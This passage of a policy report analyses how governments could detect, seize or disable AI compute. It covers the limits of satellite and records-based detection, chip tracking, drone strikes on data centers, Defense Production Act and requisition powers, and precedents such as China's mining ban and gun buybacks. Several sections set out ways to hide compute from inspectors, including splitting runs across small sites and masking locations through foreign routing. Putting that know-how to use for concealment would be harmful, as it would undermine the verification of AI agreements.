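| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A few ordinary air-conditioning condensers | A large share of all commercial buildings |

The largest of these sites stands out because it has a row of cooling towers beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, although that 3% is still more than 100,000 buildings. A site a tenth as large has no cooling towers. The smallest site, no bigger than a shipping container, uses a type of cooling unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

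Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts and may fail below that. The evidence for this threshold is thin and comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

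Four misses do not prove that small sites can't be found, because a program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They do not give a rate of false alarms, which would matter in a national search. If the program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of several million commercial buildings would produce thousands of false leads.

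Electricity records can also help identify data centers, because their power use stays fairly flat while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and many factories also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but it can't tell from the load what the customer is doing with the power.

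A government could send inspectors to every data center above 10 megawatts in its territory within weeks, because there are relatively few of them. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023, with 70% confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325. They thought this was probably an undercount, because they lacked data on companies' private facilities and on China. They also estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers were above 0.1 megawatts. A government with a list of the smaller ones in its territory could probably visit them too, over a longer period. But the estimate covers only places already known to be data centers, so it leaves out racks of AI chips in offices or factories.

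Deliberately hiding a site makes it less likely to be detected, whatever its size, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Sites that can do a given task are also getting smaller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites estimates that training methods become about three times as efficient each year, and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. Together, these gains reduce the power needed to train a model of fixed ability by a factor of almost five per year. A training run that needs 10 megawatts today would need about 2 megawatts in a year and less than half a megawatt in two years, if it took the same amount of time. At that point the site would look like a hotel or a supermarket. Large sites benefit from the same improvements, so the small site would not necessarily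 catch up with them.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart conclude that an international agreement should focus on chips and treat the search for buildings as secondary, partly because a large project could be split across small sites. A project that needs 100,000 H100s might use 20 sites with 5,000 each, if it can train one model across all of them. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

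They also argue that a list of data centers is a poor substitute for a list of chips. More than 80% of the power that data centers use goes to work other than AI, so inspectors would spend most of their time in the wrong places. Some of those places run classified government networks, and states would be reluctant to let inspectors in. Inspectors would still have to look for AI chips inside each building.

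The supply chain makes it practical to track chips from the factory instead. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to its data center, where they could count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. This works for small clusters as well as large ones because the record begins before the chip leaves the factory.

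Chips could also report their own locations. Each chip would answer messages from servers in known places and sign its answers with a secret digital key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond of the server's message must come from a chip less than 150 kilometers away. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before anyone could rely on this method.

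Tracking that starts now would miss the tens of millions of H100-equivalents that have already left the factory. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call existing chips a challenge, though they think inspectors could establish the location and owner of many of them afterwards. The untracked share would shrink quickly if sales kept growing. With the total stock increasing 2.5-fold each year, a complete record of new chips would cover 60% of all the AI compute ever sold after one year and 84% after two. A consolidator that can wait therefore has less need to find the old chips, but one that wants to act this year would have to find them with the other methods.

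Gaming cards do not fit this scheme well. Scher and Thiergart define AI chips using American export control rules, which consider a chip's performance and whether its maker markets it for data centers. They warn that if people could pool gaming cards for large training runs, inspectors would face a major problem, and solving it could seriously harm privacy.

### Searching at home and abroad

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks for an international agreement, each of which could provide evidence of a violation even if the others failed. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The scheme uses satellite images and public information only as supplements, because they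 cover too little or a determined violator could get around them.

The scheme mainly checks how known chips are used, and only part of it helps to find unknown ones. A power sensor, for example, can only be installed in a data center that has already been found. To find hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues rely on tracking chips from the factory, hardware that won't run without authorization, and people who know about the site. Large AI projects employ many such people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, not counting most of the workers who build and maintain the data centers. A small cluster needs far fewer people, and the numbers may fall further as AI takes over more of the work.

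Combining methods raises the chance of detection, but perhaps by less than it seems. Suppose satellite images would find 60% of the sites of a certain size and informants would find 50%. If the two methods were independent, together they would find 80%. But small sites look ordinary and have few employees, so the two methods will tend to miss the same ones.

A foreign government can use satellites, spies, trade data and public documents to find many AI data centers. Strider, a commercial intelligence firm, identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers, 106 of them operating. It is hard to tell how complete such a list is, because outsiders do not know the true total. A foreign government also cannot require a Chinese utility to hand over its customers' bills, and China could refuse to let drones or aircraft fly over a suspected site.

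A government searching its own territory has much better information. It can order utilities to list every customer with a large, steady load, and it can compare customs entries for chips and servers with the sales records of Nvidia, server makers and distributors. Tax records also help, because companies normally want to deduct the cost of expensive equipment. At $28,000 per chip, even 100 H100s cost $2.8 million. Purchases of that size leave invoices, and often loans and insurance policies, even if the building looks ordinary. Records are therefore most valuable for finding mid-sized clusters, where satellite images are least useful.

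Scher and Thiergart make a similar distinction. They think watching data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, because companies are generally less able or willing than a foreign state to run secret facilities.

Sales records lose track of some chips. The best measure of this is smuggling into China, which by the end of 2025 amounted to about 1.5 to 8% of the world's stock. The share of chips no longer held by their recorded buyer is at least this high, since the estimate leaves out other unrecorded resales. But the smuggled chips crossed a border that the American government could not fully police, and chips that stay in the United States may be easier to track.

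As a rough estimate, a government searching its own territory could find nearly all the large data centers and 80 to 95% of the compute in mid-sized clusters. Abroad, it might find most of the large data centers but less than half of the mid-sized clusters. No published trial has tested these estimates, and those for mid-sized clusters are especially uncertain.

### The household computer

Utility records are practically useless for finding a single gaming PC. An average American home uses about 1.1 kilowatts, based on Scher and Thiergart's comparison of 6 megawatts with 5,500 homes. A powerful graphics card draws around 450 watts when busy, so using it for three hours a day adds about 56 watts, or 5%, to the household's average. An electric car or a heater adds far more, and a card running a language model uses power much as it would for a game.

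The PC may still leave traces in company records. The retailer may have recorded the buyer's name, payment card and delivery address. The owner may have registered the warranty. Software that updates graphics drivers usually has to identify the card, as do many gaming services, which may link it to an account and an internet address. A website that offers open-weight models may record who downloads them. A government could order companies under its authority to hand over these records.

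Little is known about how complete these records are. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activities that use thousands of high-end chips, and Scher and Thiergart discuss consumer hardware only briefly. Like Koopmanschap and Barten, they do not measure what share of household devices a government could identify from purchase, account or software records. The number of gaming computers is also uncertain.

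Each kind of record probably has different gaps. Purchase records identify the first buyer, who may since have sold the computer, given it away or moved house. Cash sales and sales between private individuals may leave no useful record. Account and software records are more current, but they cover only machines that connect to the service, and an internet address may be shared by a whole family or a student residence. Download records show that someone obtained a model, but not which machine runs it.

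Gaps in purchase records can add up quickly, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If 80% of cards have a purchase record with a name, 70% of those still belong to the first buyer, and 80% of those buyers live at the recorded address, the records would give the right address for about 45% of the cards. Account records would help find some of the rest. For 20 million gaming computers, the purchase records would give 9 million correct addresses and several million outdated ones. Most people on the list would use their cards for games, because owning a card is no sign of using it for AI.

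Household computers become easier to notice when many of them work on one project. In a data center, the heavy traffic between chips during training stays inside the building, where outside surveillance cannot detect it. Computers in different homes have to exchange their results over the internet, and the project has to recruit and coordinate their owners. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably detect an attempt to pool large amounts of consumer hardware. Someone who runs a finished model at home needs no partners and, once the model is on the machine, no internet connection.

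## What governments have done to large data centers by law and by force

No government has publicly seized a large AI data center for its own use. The two closest cases occurred in early 2026. On February 24, the US defense secretary threatened to compel the AI company Anthropic to supply its models on the Pentagon's terms, but the threat did not cover the company's chips. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, disabling buildings without capturing them.

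### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

Drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and in some places the fire suppression systems caused water damage. The Uptime Institute called it the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

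Amazon divides its cloud into 39 regions, each with at least three "availability zones". A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network, and all zones in a region are within 100 kilometers of each other. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which was more than this design could handle. Bahrain lost one zone.

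Rented servers, file storage and databases failed, disrupting the businesses that depended on them. Tom's Hardware lists the ride-sharing and delivery platform Careem, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, and three of the country's largest banks. Chan (2026) points out in *Iran's revenge* that the damage stayed local, whereas faults in Amazon's software have caused outages around the world.

Recovery took far longer than the first reports suggested. Two days after the strikes, Amazon said that work at the Emirati sites was making progress. On April 30, Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services there were still disrupted. Not all the damage dated from March 1, because Iran had hit the sites more than once by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.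 On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not restore the equipment and data held only in one of the Emirati zones. The Bahrain region was effectively offline. Amazon, which planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure that year, was replacing what had been damaged but gave no completion date, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

Disabling a data center is easy because the attacker doesn't have to reach the chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, explained that chillers, generators and turbines stand in the open, and that a site can go offline if it loses some of its chillers. The fences, guards and cameras at these sites are there to stop intruders on foot.

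Iran gained no computing power from the strikes. Its Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked because Amazon supports the US military, but it is not known whether any military work stopped. The strikes also had a limited effect on customers' access to computing power. Customers lost local servers and any data they had not copied elsewhere, but most moved to Amazon's other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. To deny computing power to a determined rival by force, a consolidator would have to disable most of the large sites that could host the rival's work. The outages involved ordinary cloud services, so they don't show how many AI chips Amazon lost, if any.

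Governments and companies may now protect these buildings better. The Emirates is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, and a former White House official has suggested missile defenses for sites in the region. Either measure would make a site harder to disable from the air but would do little against a government that already controls the territory.

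### What the Defense Production Act allows

A government acting at home can send a letter instead of a drone. The best-known American law for this purpose is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War so that the president could direct private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes four powers that matter here:

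- Priority: the president can require a company to fill a government order before anyone else's. The government uses this power regularly, including for software.
- Compelled contracts: the president can require a company to accept a contract that it would rather refuse.
- Allocation: the president can decide how "materials, services, and facilities" are distributed, on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for national defense. In the Korean War, the government used this power to ration copper and aluminum.
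- Information: the government can demand reports from companies. President Biden used this power to make AI developers report on their training runs, under an order that the government has since rescinded.

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon did not allow the military to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a Friday deadline to drop the restrictions and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused.

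Rozenshtein argues that what the government can demand under the act depends on whether it is asking for an existing product or a new one. If it wanted the same Claude model without the contractual restrictions, the government could argue that only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could reply that it sells no unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein considers this a close question, though the act's broad wording on allocation arguably favors the government. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The act does not clearly authorize the government to demand new products, and its regulations let companies reject priority orders for things they don't supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech, but no court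 has settled that question.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead of testing any of this in court, as *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* recounts. Its author is a former engineer at a leading AI company who writes as jhallard. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, although a federal court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August.

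Anthropic's main objection would be much weaker coming from a cloud company. Amazon already rents out computing power by the hour, so an order for more of it would not be an order for a new product. A priority order could put government jobs at the front of the queue. An allocation order could perhaps assign most of a data center's capacity to the government and leave other customers with almost nothing, while Amazon still owned the chips and ran the building.

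No court has ruled on such an order, and presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Because refusal is a crime, a company that objected would probably obey under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days.

The act does not let a president take ownership of a data center. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953.

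The remaining powers also have an expiry date, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved from September 30, 2026 to December 11 as part of a stopgap spending bill. The House cleared the bill by 370 votes to 48 on September 1, and it became law the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was still relying on the act in late October, when it announced plans to raise fuel production. Without another extension, most of the powers end on December 11. Congress has renewed the act many times, so a long lapse seems unlikely, but a consolidator could not count on having these powers on any given day.

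### Requisition and emergency powers

Some older laws allow the government to take possession of private facilities. Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, if a company refuses a priority order for military supplies, the president can take over its plant and run it, in return for fair compensation. The section applies to "articles or materials", and it is unclear whether computing power is either.

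The most important court case on this subject also dates from the Korean War. In April 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the laws permitting such seizures, and relied instead on the president's constitutional powers. In June, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

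The government had held the mills for about eight weeks by then, and it kept very little of lasting value when it gave them back. Eight weeks controlling a large data center could be worth much more, because that is long enough for a major training run, and the government might keep the trained model after returning the building. A court can limit a consolidator only if the court acts quickly and the consolidator obeys.

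The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies to threats from abroad and to property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, so it is poorly suited to taking chips that belong to Amazon or Google. A president could use it to freeze a foreign company's data center in the United States, or to forbid American cloud companies from serving certain foreign customers. Freezing keeps the owner from using or selling the property but does not transfer it to the government. The president can confiscate property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack, and only from foreign parties involved.

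Courts have also stopped presidents from using this law too broadly. In 2020, federal judges blocked President Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because the law exempts the exchange of information. In early 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein thinks the tariff ruling suggests that judges will be skeptical when the government claims vast powers based on ambiguous wording. That skepticism could also affect an unusual use of the Defense Production Act.

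Eminent domain has no such foreign limit, but Congress has to authorize the taking, and compensation could plausibly reach hundreds of billions of dollars even before adding the buildings. At $28,000 per H100, the roughly 29 million H100-equivalents in the United States in September 2026 would cost about $800 billion, though the real figure might be much lower because newer chips cost less for the same speed and older ones have lost value. The expense is a serious obstacle to owning everything, but taking control of the chips for a year, or only withholding them from others, would be cheaper.

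These limits hold only if the law stays as it is. In jhallard's view, a determined enough government can rewrite it. That seems right for a government with a majority in Congress, and a consolidator might not care about the law at all. Legal limits may still delay a seizure, which could give owners time to move or hide their chips.

### What a captured site needs

Suppose a consolidator has taken a building without a fight, and the chips inside are undamaged. It then has to keep them working.

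Whoever seizes a large data center first needs power to run it, and the largest sites need close to a gigawatt for their computers alone. A government that seizes a site in its own country can order the local utility to keep supplying it. An invading army would need a working regional grid or enough fuel for on-site generators, and the cooling system would have to survive the fighting. Retreating owners could also disable the chillers, so an attacker might capture a building full of good chips that it can't switch on for months.

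A data center with poor outside connections can still train a model if someone brings in the data on disks. But serving a model to millions of users requires fast outside links, which other companies or countries may be able to cut.

Credentials could be a bigger problem. Operators usually manage servers through remote accounts and encrypt the data stored on them. An owner with warning could lock the captor out or delete the models remotely. With ordinary Nvidia servers, the captor could probably erase the machines and install widely available software, losing the data but keeping the computing power. Other equipment may be harder to reuse. Amazon's servers use the company's own security chips to check that their basic software comes from Amazon. Google's TPUs, which made up about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, depend on Google's own software to work together in large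 groups. A captor would want help from people who know these systems.

Staff also have to deal with frequent faults. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. Only three needed much manual work, because Meta's software found the faults and restarted the run. A captor without such tools would get much less useful compute from the same hardware.

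A shortage of spare parts would take longer to matter. Faults in graphics processors and their memory caused 220 of Meta's interruptions. Even if each fault had permanently disabled a chip, the cluster would have lost only about 9% of its chips in a year at that rate. The captor could keep the rest running by taking parts from broken servers, though a failed pump or transformer might stop a whole hall until a replacement arrived.

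A home government can avoid most of these problems by leaving the existing staff in place. In 1952 the commerce secretary told the steel companies' presidents to keep running their mills on behalf of the United States. A government that took over an Amazon site could do the same, replacing only people who resigned or sabotaged the work. If another AI developer took over the site, jhallard thinks it could put the capacity to new use within weeks, provided it had the necessary skill. New chip orders take months or years to arrive, which makes existing sites especially attractive to a consolidator that wants to move quickly.

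### Whether knowledge is harder to seize than buildings

jhallard's main doubt is about the companies that develop models, which have no fixed method for making a better one. Progress depends on the judgment of a small number of researchers, who can change employers easily and are often rich enough not to need the job. Money alone does not reproduce a good team. jhallard says Meta hired leading researchers with enormous pay packages and still did not return to the top group.

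A hypothetical scenario by jhallard describes how coercion could backfire. The government forces Anthropic to produce a version of Claude without safeguards. The company delivers it, but takes twice as long as usual. A few senior researchers leave, and reorganizing their teams slows everyone else. Investors worry about political interference, so the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has promised to rent. The government rescues it and demands more control in return. In the end, the government controls a company that has fallen behind, and the best models come from elsewhere.

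Each step in the scenario is plausible, though the sequence is a thought experiment and not a forecast. The scenario also depends on there being competitors for researchers, customers and investors to leave for. If a consolidator had taken all the large data centers in the country, researchers could still resign, but they would have trouble finding enough chips for their next project unless they went abroad. Progress might slow for everyone while the consolidator kept its lead.

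The argument is weaker against a consolidator that wants to withhold computing power, because switching off a data center takes very little knowledge. Some of the knowledge is also now in the models themselves, which a government can seize along with the servers that store them. jhallard expects a seized model to fall behind its competitors within a few months, but that again depends on competitors still having chips.

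Concentrated ownership makes orders easier to give. Seven American companies owned more than three quarters of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a government could address its essential demands to just those seven. Rozenshtein notes that a credible threat can make an order unnecessary, and that other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work while Anthropic held out. Cloud companies have even more to lose from a long fight with the government, since they need its permits, its contracts and its protection for sites abroad. But the seven companies can afford excellent lawyers, and a joint refusal by several of them would be much harder to manage than a refusal by one.

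Running a data center is also a more common skill than inventing a better model. So the loss of researchers is a good reason to doubt that a government could seize a leading AI company and keep it in the lead, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could take the company's computing power.

### The limit of territory

A government can send police to any building on its own soil, whoever owns it. It can reach sites abroad by giving orders to companies based at home, which can pass the orders on to their foreign sites. The United States has used this method to obtain data under the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American providers to hand over data they control, even if it is stored in another country.

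Either the US government or the host country can shut down an American company's data center abroad. Washington could order Amazon to cut off every customer in Bahrain, and Amazon could do so remotely from the United States. Washington could also order Amazon to run government jobs there, but Bahrain could cut the power, send in its police or stop the chips from leaving the country. The US government can therefore easily withhold the computing power of these data centers from others, but it can rely on that power less for its own use.

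This overlap will matter more if companies build the large sites they plan abroad. Kahn reports that the planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. In a dispute, the Emirates would control the land and the electricity, while the United States could pressure the American companies involved and stop deliveries of new chips.

About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The American government could reach between 72% and 90% of the total through orders at home and through American companies. The upper figure is too high because it assumes that every data center outside China either belongs to an American company or is in a country that cooperates. The Chinese government would start with about 10%, plus whatever Chinese companies own abroad.

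Beyond that, a consolidator would need force, which can disable a data center much more easily than capture it. A state could damage a rival's data centers from hundreds of kilometers away, as Iran did. To use them, it would have to occupy the land, protect the power and cooling, and find people willing to run the machines, and the rival would have strong reason to destroy them first. The chance of seizing a large site at home, once it is found, may be 90% or more if Congress and the courts go along. The chance of seizing one in a hostile nuclear-armed state is close to zero.

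## Past attempts to confiscate goods held by many people

No state has tried to collect gaming computers, which would mean dealing with millions of households instead of the single owner and address of a large data center. The closest precedent is China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining, which shut down computing hardware in industrial halls and private homes. Governments have also ordered people to hand over guns, gold coins and radio sets, and the results show roughly how many people obey such an order.

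Authorities don't have to search for owners who comply, so the recovery rate from one of these campaigns reflects both the chance of finding a device and the chance of taking it.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess at the answer to a numerical puzzle, and whoever guesses right first earns new bitcoins. The network's total guessing speed, called its hashrate, is now hundreds of exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses. Bitcoin machines can only mine, but in 2021 many people mined another cryptocurrency, ether, on the same graphics cards that run games and AI models.

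China's share of bitcoin mining fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before the ban, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* by Rauchs (2021) of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which maps mining by country. The crackdown began in May, and under a June notice in Sichuan, power companies had to cut off every mine by a Sunday deadline and local governments had to search for hidden ones (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021). A former miner described working groups that came to check that the machines were gone.

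*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the world's hashrate dropped 38% that month and that declared mining in mainland China fell to zero. China's share of the hashrate then rebounded to 22.3% in September 2021 and was 21.1% the following January, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

The Cambridge map stops there. The University of Cambridge later surveyed 49 mining firms and found 75.4% of reported activity in the United States, but a firm that mines illegally has good reason not to answer. Recent figures for China come from Luxor, a mining services company. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* explains that Luxor combines pool data with machine sales and software trends. The newest figure is in Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

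| Period | China's share of bitcoin mining | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% declared | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Luxor |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | Luxor |

The data firm CryptoQuant put the share higher, at 15 to 20% in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*.

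China's share of mining fell, but its total mining rate grew. The whole network ran at about 150 EH/s in early 2021, so China's 46% was about 70 EH/s. Its 12.2% in June 2026 was about 115 EH/s. This does not mean that China has more mining hardware than before the ban, because newer machines make many more guesses for the same electricity. Preliminary Cambridge research puts the network's electricity use at 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). If Chinese machines are as efficient as the average, illegal mining there draws about 2.3 gigawatts, more than twice as much as the computers at the largest AI data center.

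### Estimating where the machines are

Most miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and divides the reward. The pool's server receives each miner's internet address, which normally indicates a country. A few pools add up their hashrate by country and send only the totals to Cambridge. According to the Cambridge centre's methodology page, the participating pools covered between 32% and 38% of the world's hashrate, and the centre's map relies on the assumption that the rest is spread across countries in the same proportions.

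A miner can defeat this method by routing traffic through another country. Germany and Ireland had persistently high shares on the map, although Cambridge knows of no meaningful mining in either. The sample may also be skewed because it consists mainly of pools that once had their headquarters in China.

China's reported hashrate of zero for July and August 2021 is almost certainly wrong. Nobody could have built hidden sites for a fifth of the world's mining in a month, and the Cambridge researchers think many miners concealed their location until they felt safer. The published shares allow a rough estimate of the hidden capacity. China's reported hashrate rose from zero to about 30 EH/s between August and September, while the whole network grew by about 16 EH/s. Unless miners elsewhere switched off at the same time, the other 14 EH/s, about 12% of the network in August, came from machines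 that were already running then behind foreign addresses.

The 38% drop in June is much more reliable, because the total can be calculated from how often the network solves a puzzle, wherever the machines are. So most Chinese miners did switch off, and a substantial minority seem to have come back within weeks.

### Large, medium and small miners

The ban affected miners differently depending on their size. The largest operators had money and foreign contacts, and many shipped their machines to Kazakhstan or the United States, as CNBC reported in December 2021. Medium-sized miners did worst. Their power use was easy to spot, and they struggled to sell their machines because so many others were for sale. Many small miners stayed.

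One of them, whom CNBC calls Ben, had about 6,000 machines. He plugged 1,000 into industrial power lines around the country, wherever friends had capacity to spare. The other 5,000 ran on hydropower at two sites in Sichuan, and at one he had leased an entire off-grid power plant. When officials called the plant's owner about suspicious activity, the owner covered for him. Ben switched off for a few days, disguised his traffic better and started again. In Forkast's *Beijing banned crypto mining, so China miners went underground*, a smaller holder said he still had more than 20 machines at five rural sites.

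Ben's two hydropower sites drew 12 and 8 megawatts, as much as an AI data center with around ten thousand H100s. An AI operator might not be able to repeat his success. Bitcoin miners can put their machines beside a remote dam because the machines work in basic buildings, tolerate interruptions and need little internet bandwidth.

The authorities also went after people who mined at home with graphics cards. They knew the internet addresses of the main mining pools, so the state-owned internet providers could identify customers who connected to those pools. Some providers telephoned suspected miners and then sent staff to check, according to The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021). Jiangsu province found more than 4,500 suspicious addresses, which together used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 2.4 kilowatts per address, about twice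 the consumption of an American home.

Finding an address did not always lead to a visit. Zhejiang province screened nearly 4,700 addresses and traced 184 of them to 77 public bodies, according to The Block's *China's Zhejiang busts GPU miners earning crypto in government agencies* (2021). Inspectors then visited just over 20 of those bodies. The province was looking for misuse of public resources, so these numbers are little help in estimating how many private homes it could have searched.

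Graphics-card miners adapted quickly. When Sparkpool, China's largest ether pool, closed in September 2021, its customers' graphics cards were making about 160 trillion guesses per second. Within two weeks a rival, F2Pool, had grown from 75 trillion guesses per second to more than 165 trillion, even though it officially refused customers who connected from inside China.

### Few machines confiscated

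Officials physically took only a small part of the hardware. The city of Dongguan seized 2,957 machines in about five and a half months, Yunfu seized 554 and Mudanjiang just over 60, according to Forkast. CoinGape reported a seizure of 10,100 from one warehouse in Inner Mongolia. These add up to fewer than 14,000. If the average machine in early 2021 made 70 trillion guesses per second, China had about a million machines, and officials took 1.4% of them in these four places. There were certainly other raids, but the crackdown worked mainly by cutting the power and frightening the owners.

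After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, many of the machines restarted abroad. By December, the world's Bitcoin hashrate had almost returned to its level before the ban. A similar outcome would be bad for a consolidator, whether it wanted to use the hardware or keep it out of everyone's hands. To prevent it, a consolidator would have to block exports of computing equipment before announcing a seizure.

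Reports of larger confiscations may overstate the lasting loss. In December 2025, a mining executive said that inspections in Xinjiang had shut down at least 400,000 machines, or about 100 EH/s. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) compared this claim with figures from mining pools. North American pools had lost even more at the same time because miners there cut their power use during a cold snap, and most pools recovered within days. The lasting loss was about 20 EH/s, which is consistent with Philpot's later estimate that about 13% of China's capacity went offline. Some miners may also have switched off their machines for the inspections and restarted them when the inspectors left.

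There is a good case that the Chinese government did not care enough to eliminate mining, though it is hard to be sure that it could have. Remote mining in Xinjiang seems to have been safe for operators who kept quiet about it, and some provinces had electricity they could not sell elsewhere. Manufacturers could still legally sell mining machines within China, and one of them, Canaan, earned 2.8% of its revenue there in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to Reuters. Tiger Brokers' *Eight Chinese Authorities Issue Enhanced Virtual Currency Regulations* reported that a new notice barred such sales only in February 2026. According to Reed Smith, the same notice orders the closure of existing mining projects, more than four years after the original ban. A state that treated hidden chips as a threat to its rule would presumably have tried harder, so the Chinese result is better read as the minimum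 such a state could achieve.

### Guns in Australia and New Zealand

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks, Australia's governments agreed to ban pump-action shotguns and most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. From October 1996 to September 1997 they bought the banned guns at market value, and after that, keeping one was a crime. Owners handed in about 640,000 guns and received a little over A$300 million.

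Nobody knows what share of the banned guns the buyback collected, because several states, including New South Wales and Queensland, had not required owners to register rifles and shotguns. The economists Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill estimated in 2010 that the buyback removed about a fifth of all privately owned guns, which implies a total of around 3.2 million. But most types of gun remained legal. If a third of the 3.2 million were of banned types, owners surrendered 60% of the banned guns. If half were, they surrendered 40%.

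New Zealand's parliament banned most semi-automatic guns in April 2019, a month after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. The police ran a buyback from June to December and paid up to 95% of a gun's base price, depending on its condition. Anyone who kept a banned gun faced up to five years in prison. By early 2020, owners had handed in about 61,000 guns or had them altered to make them legal, and the government had paid about NZ$120 million.

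New Zealand's auditor-general reviewed the scheme in 2020 and could not say how well it had worked. The country licensed gun owners but did not register most of their guns, and estimates of the number of newly banned guns ranged from 55,000 to 240,000. The police had collected more than 55,000, so the lowest estimate was too low. If the highest was correct, about three quarters of the banned guns were still in private hands.

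### Gold in the United States

On April 5, 1933, President Roosevelt ordered Americans to deliver their gold coins, bars and certificates to banks by May 1. The government paid the official price of $20.67 an ounce in other currency. People could each keep up to $100 in gold coin, as well as jewelry and rare coins. Anyone who hoarded more risked a $10,000 fine and ten years in prison.

Treasury records showed about $570 million in gold coin outside the Treasury and the Federal Reserve banks at the end of February 1933. In January 1934, $287 million was still missing, and the Treasury dropped that amount from its statistics. So about half of the recorded coin had come back in eleven months. The compliance rate was probably higher, because the missing half included coins that people had lost, melted down, taken abroad or kept lawfully.

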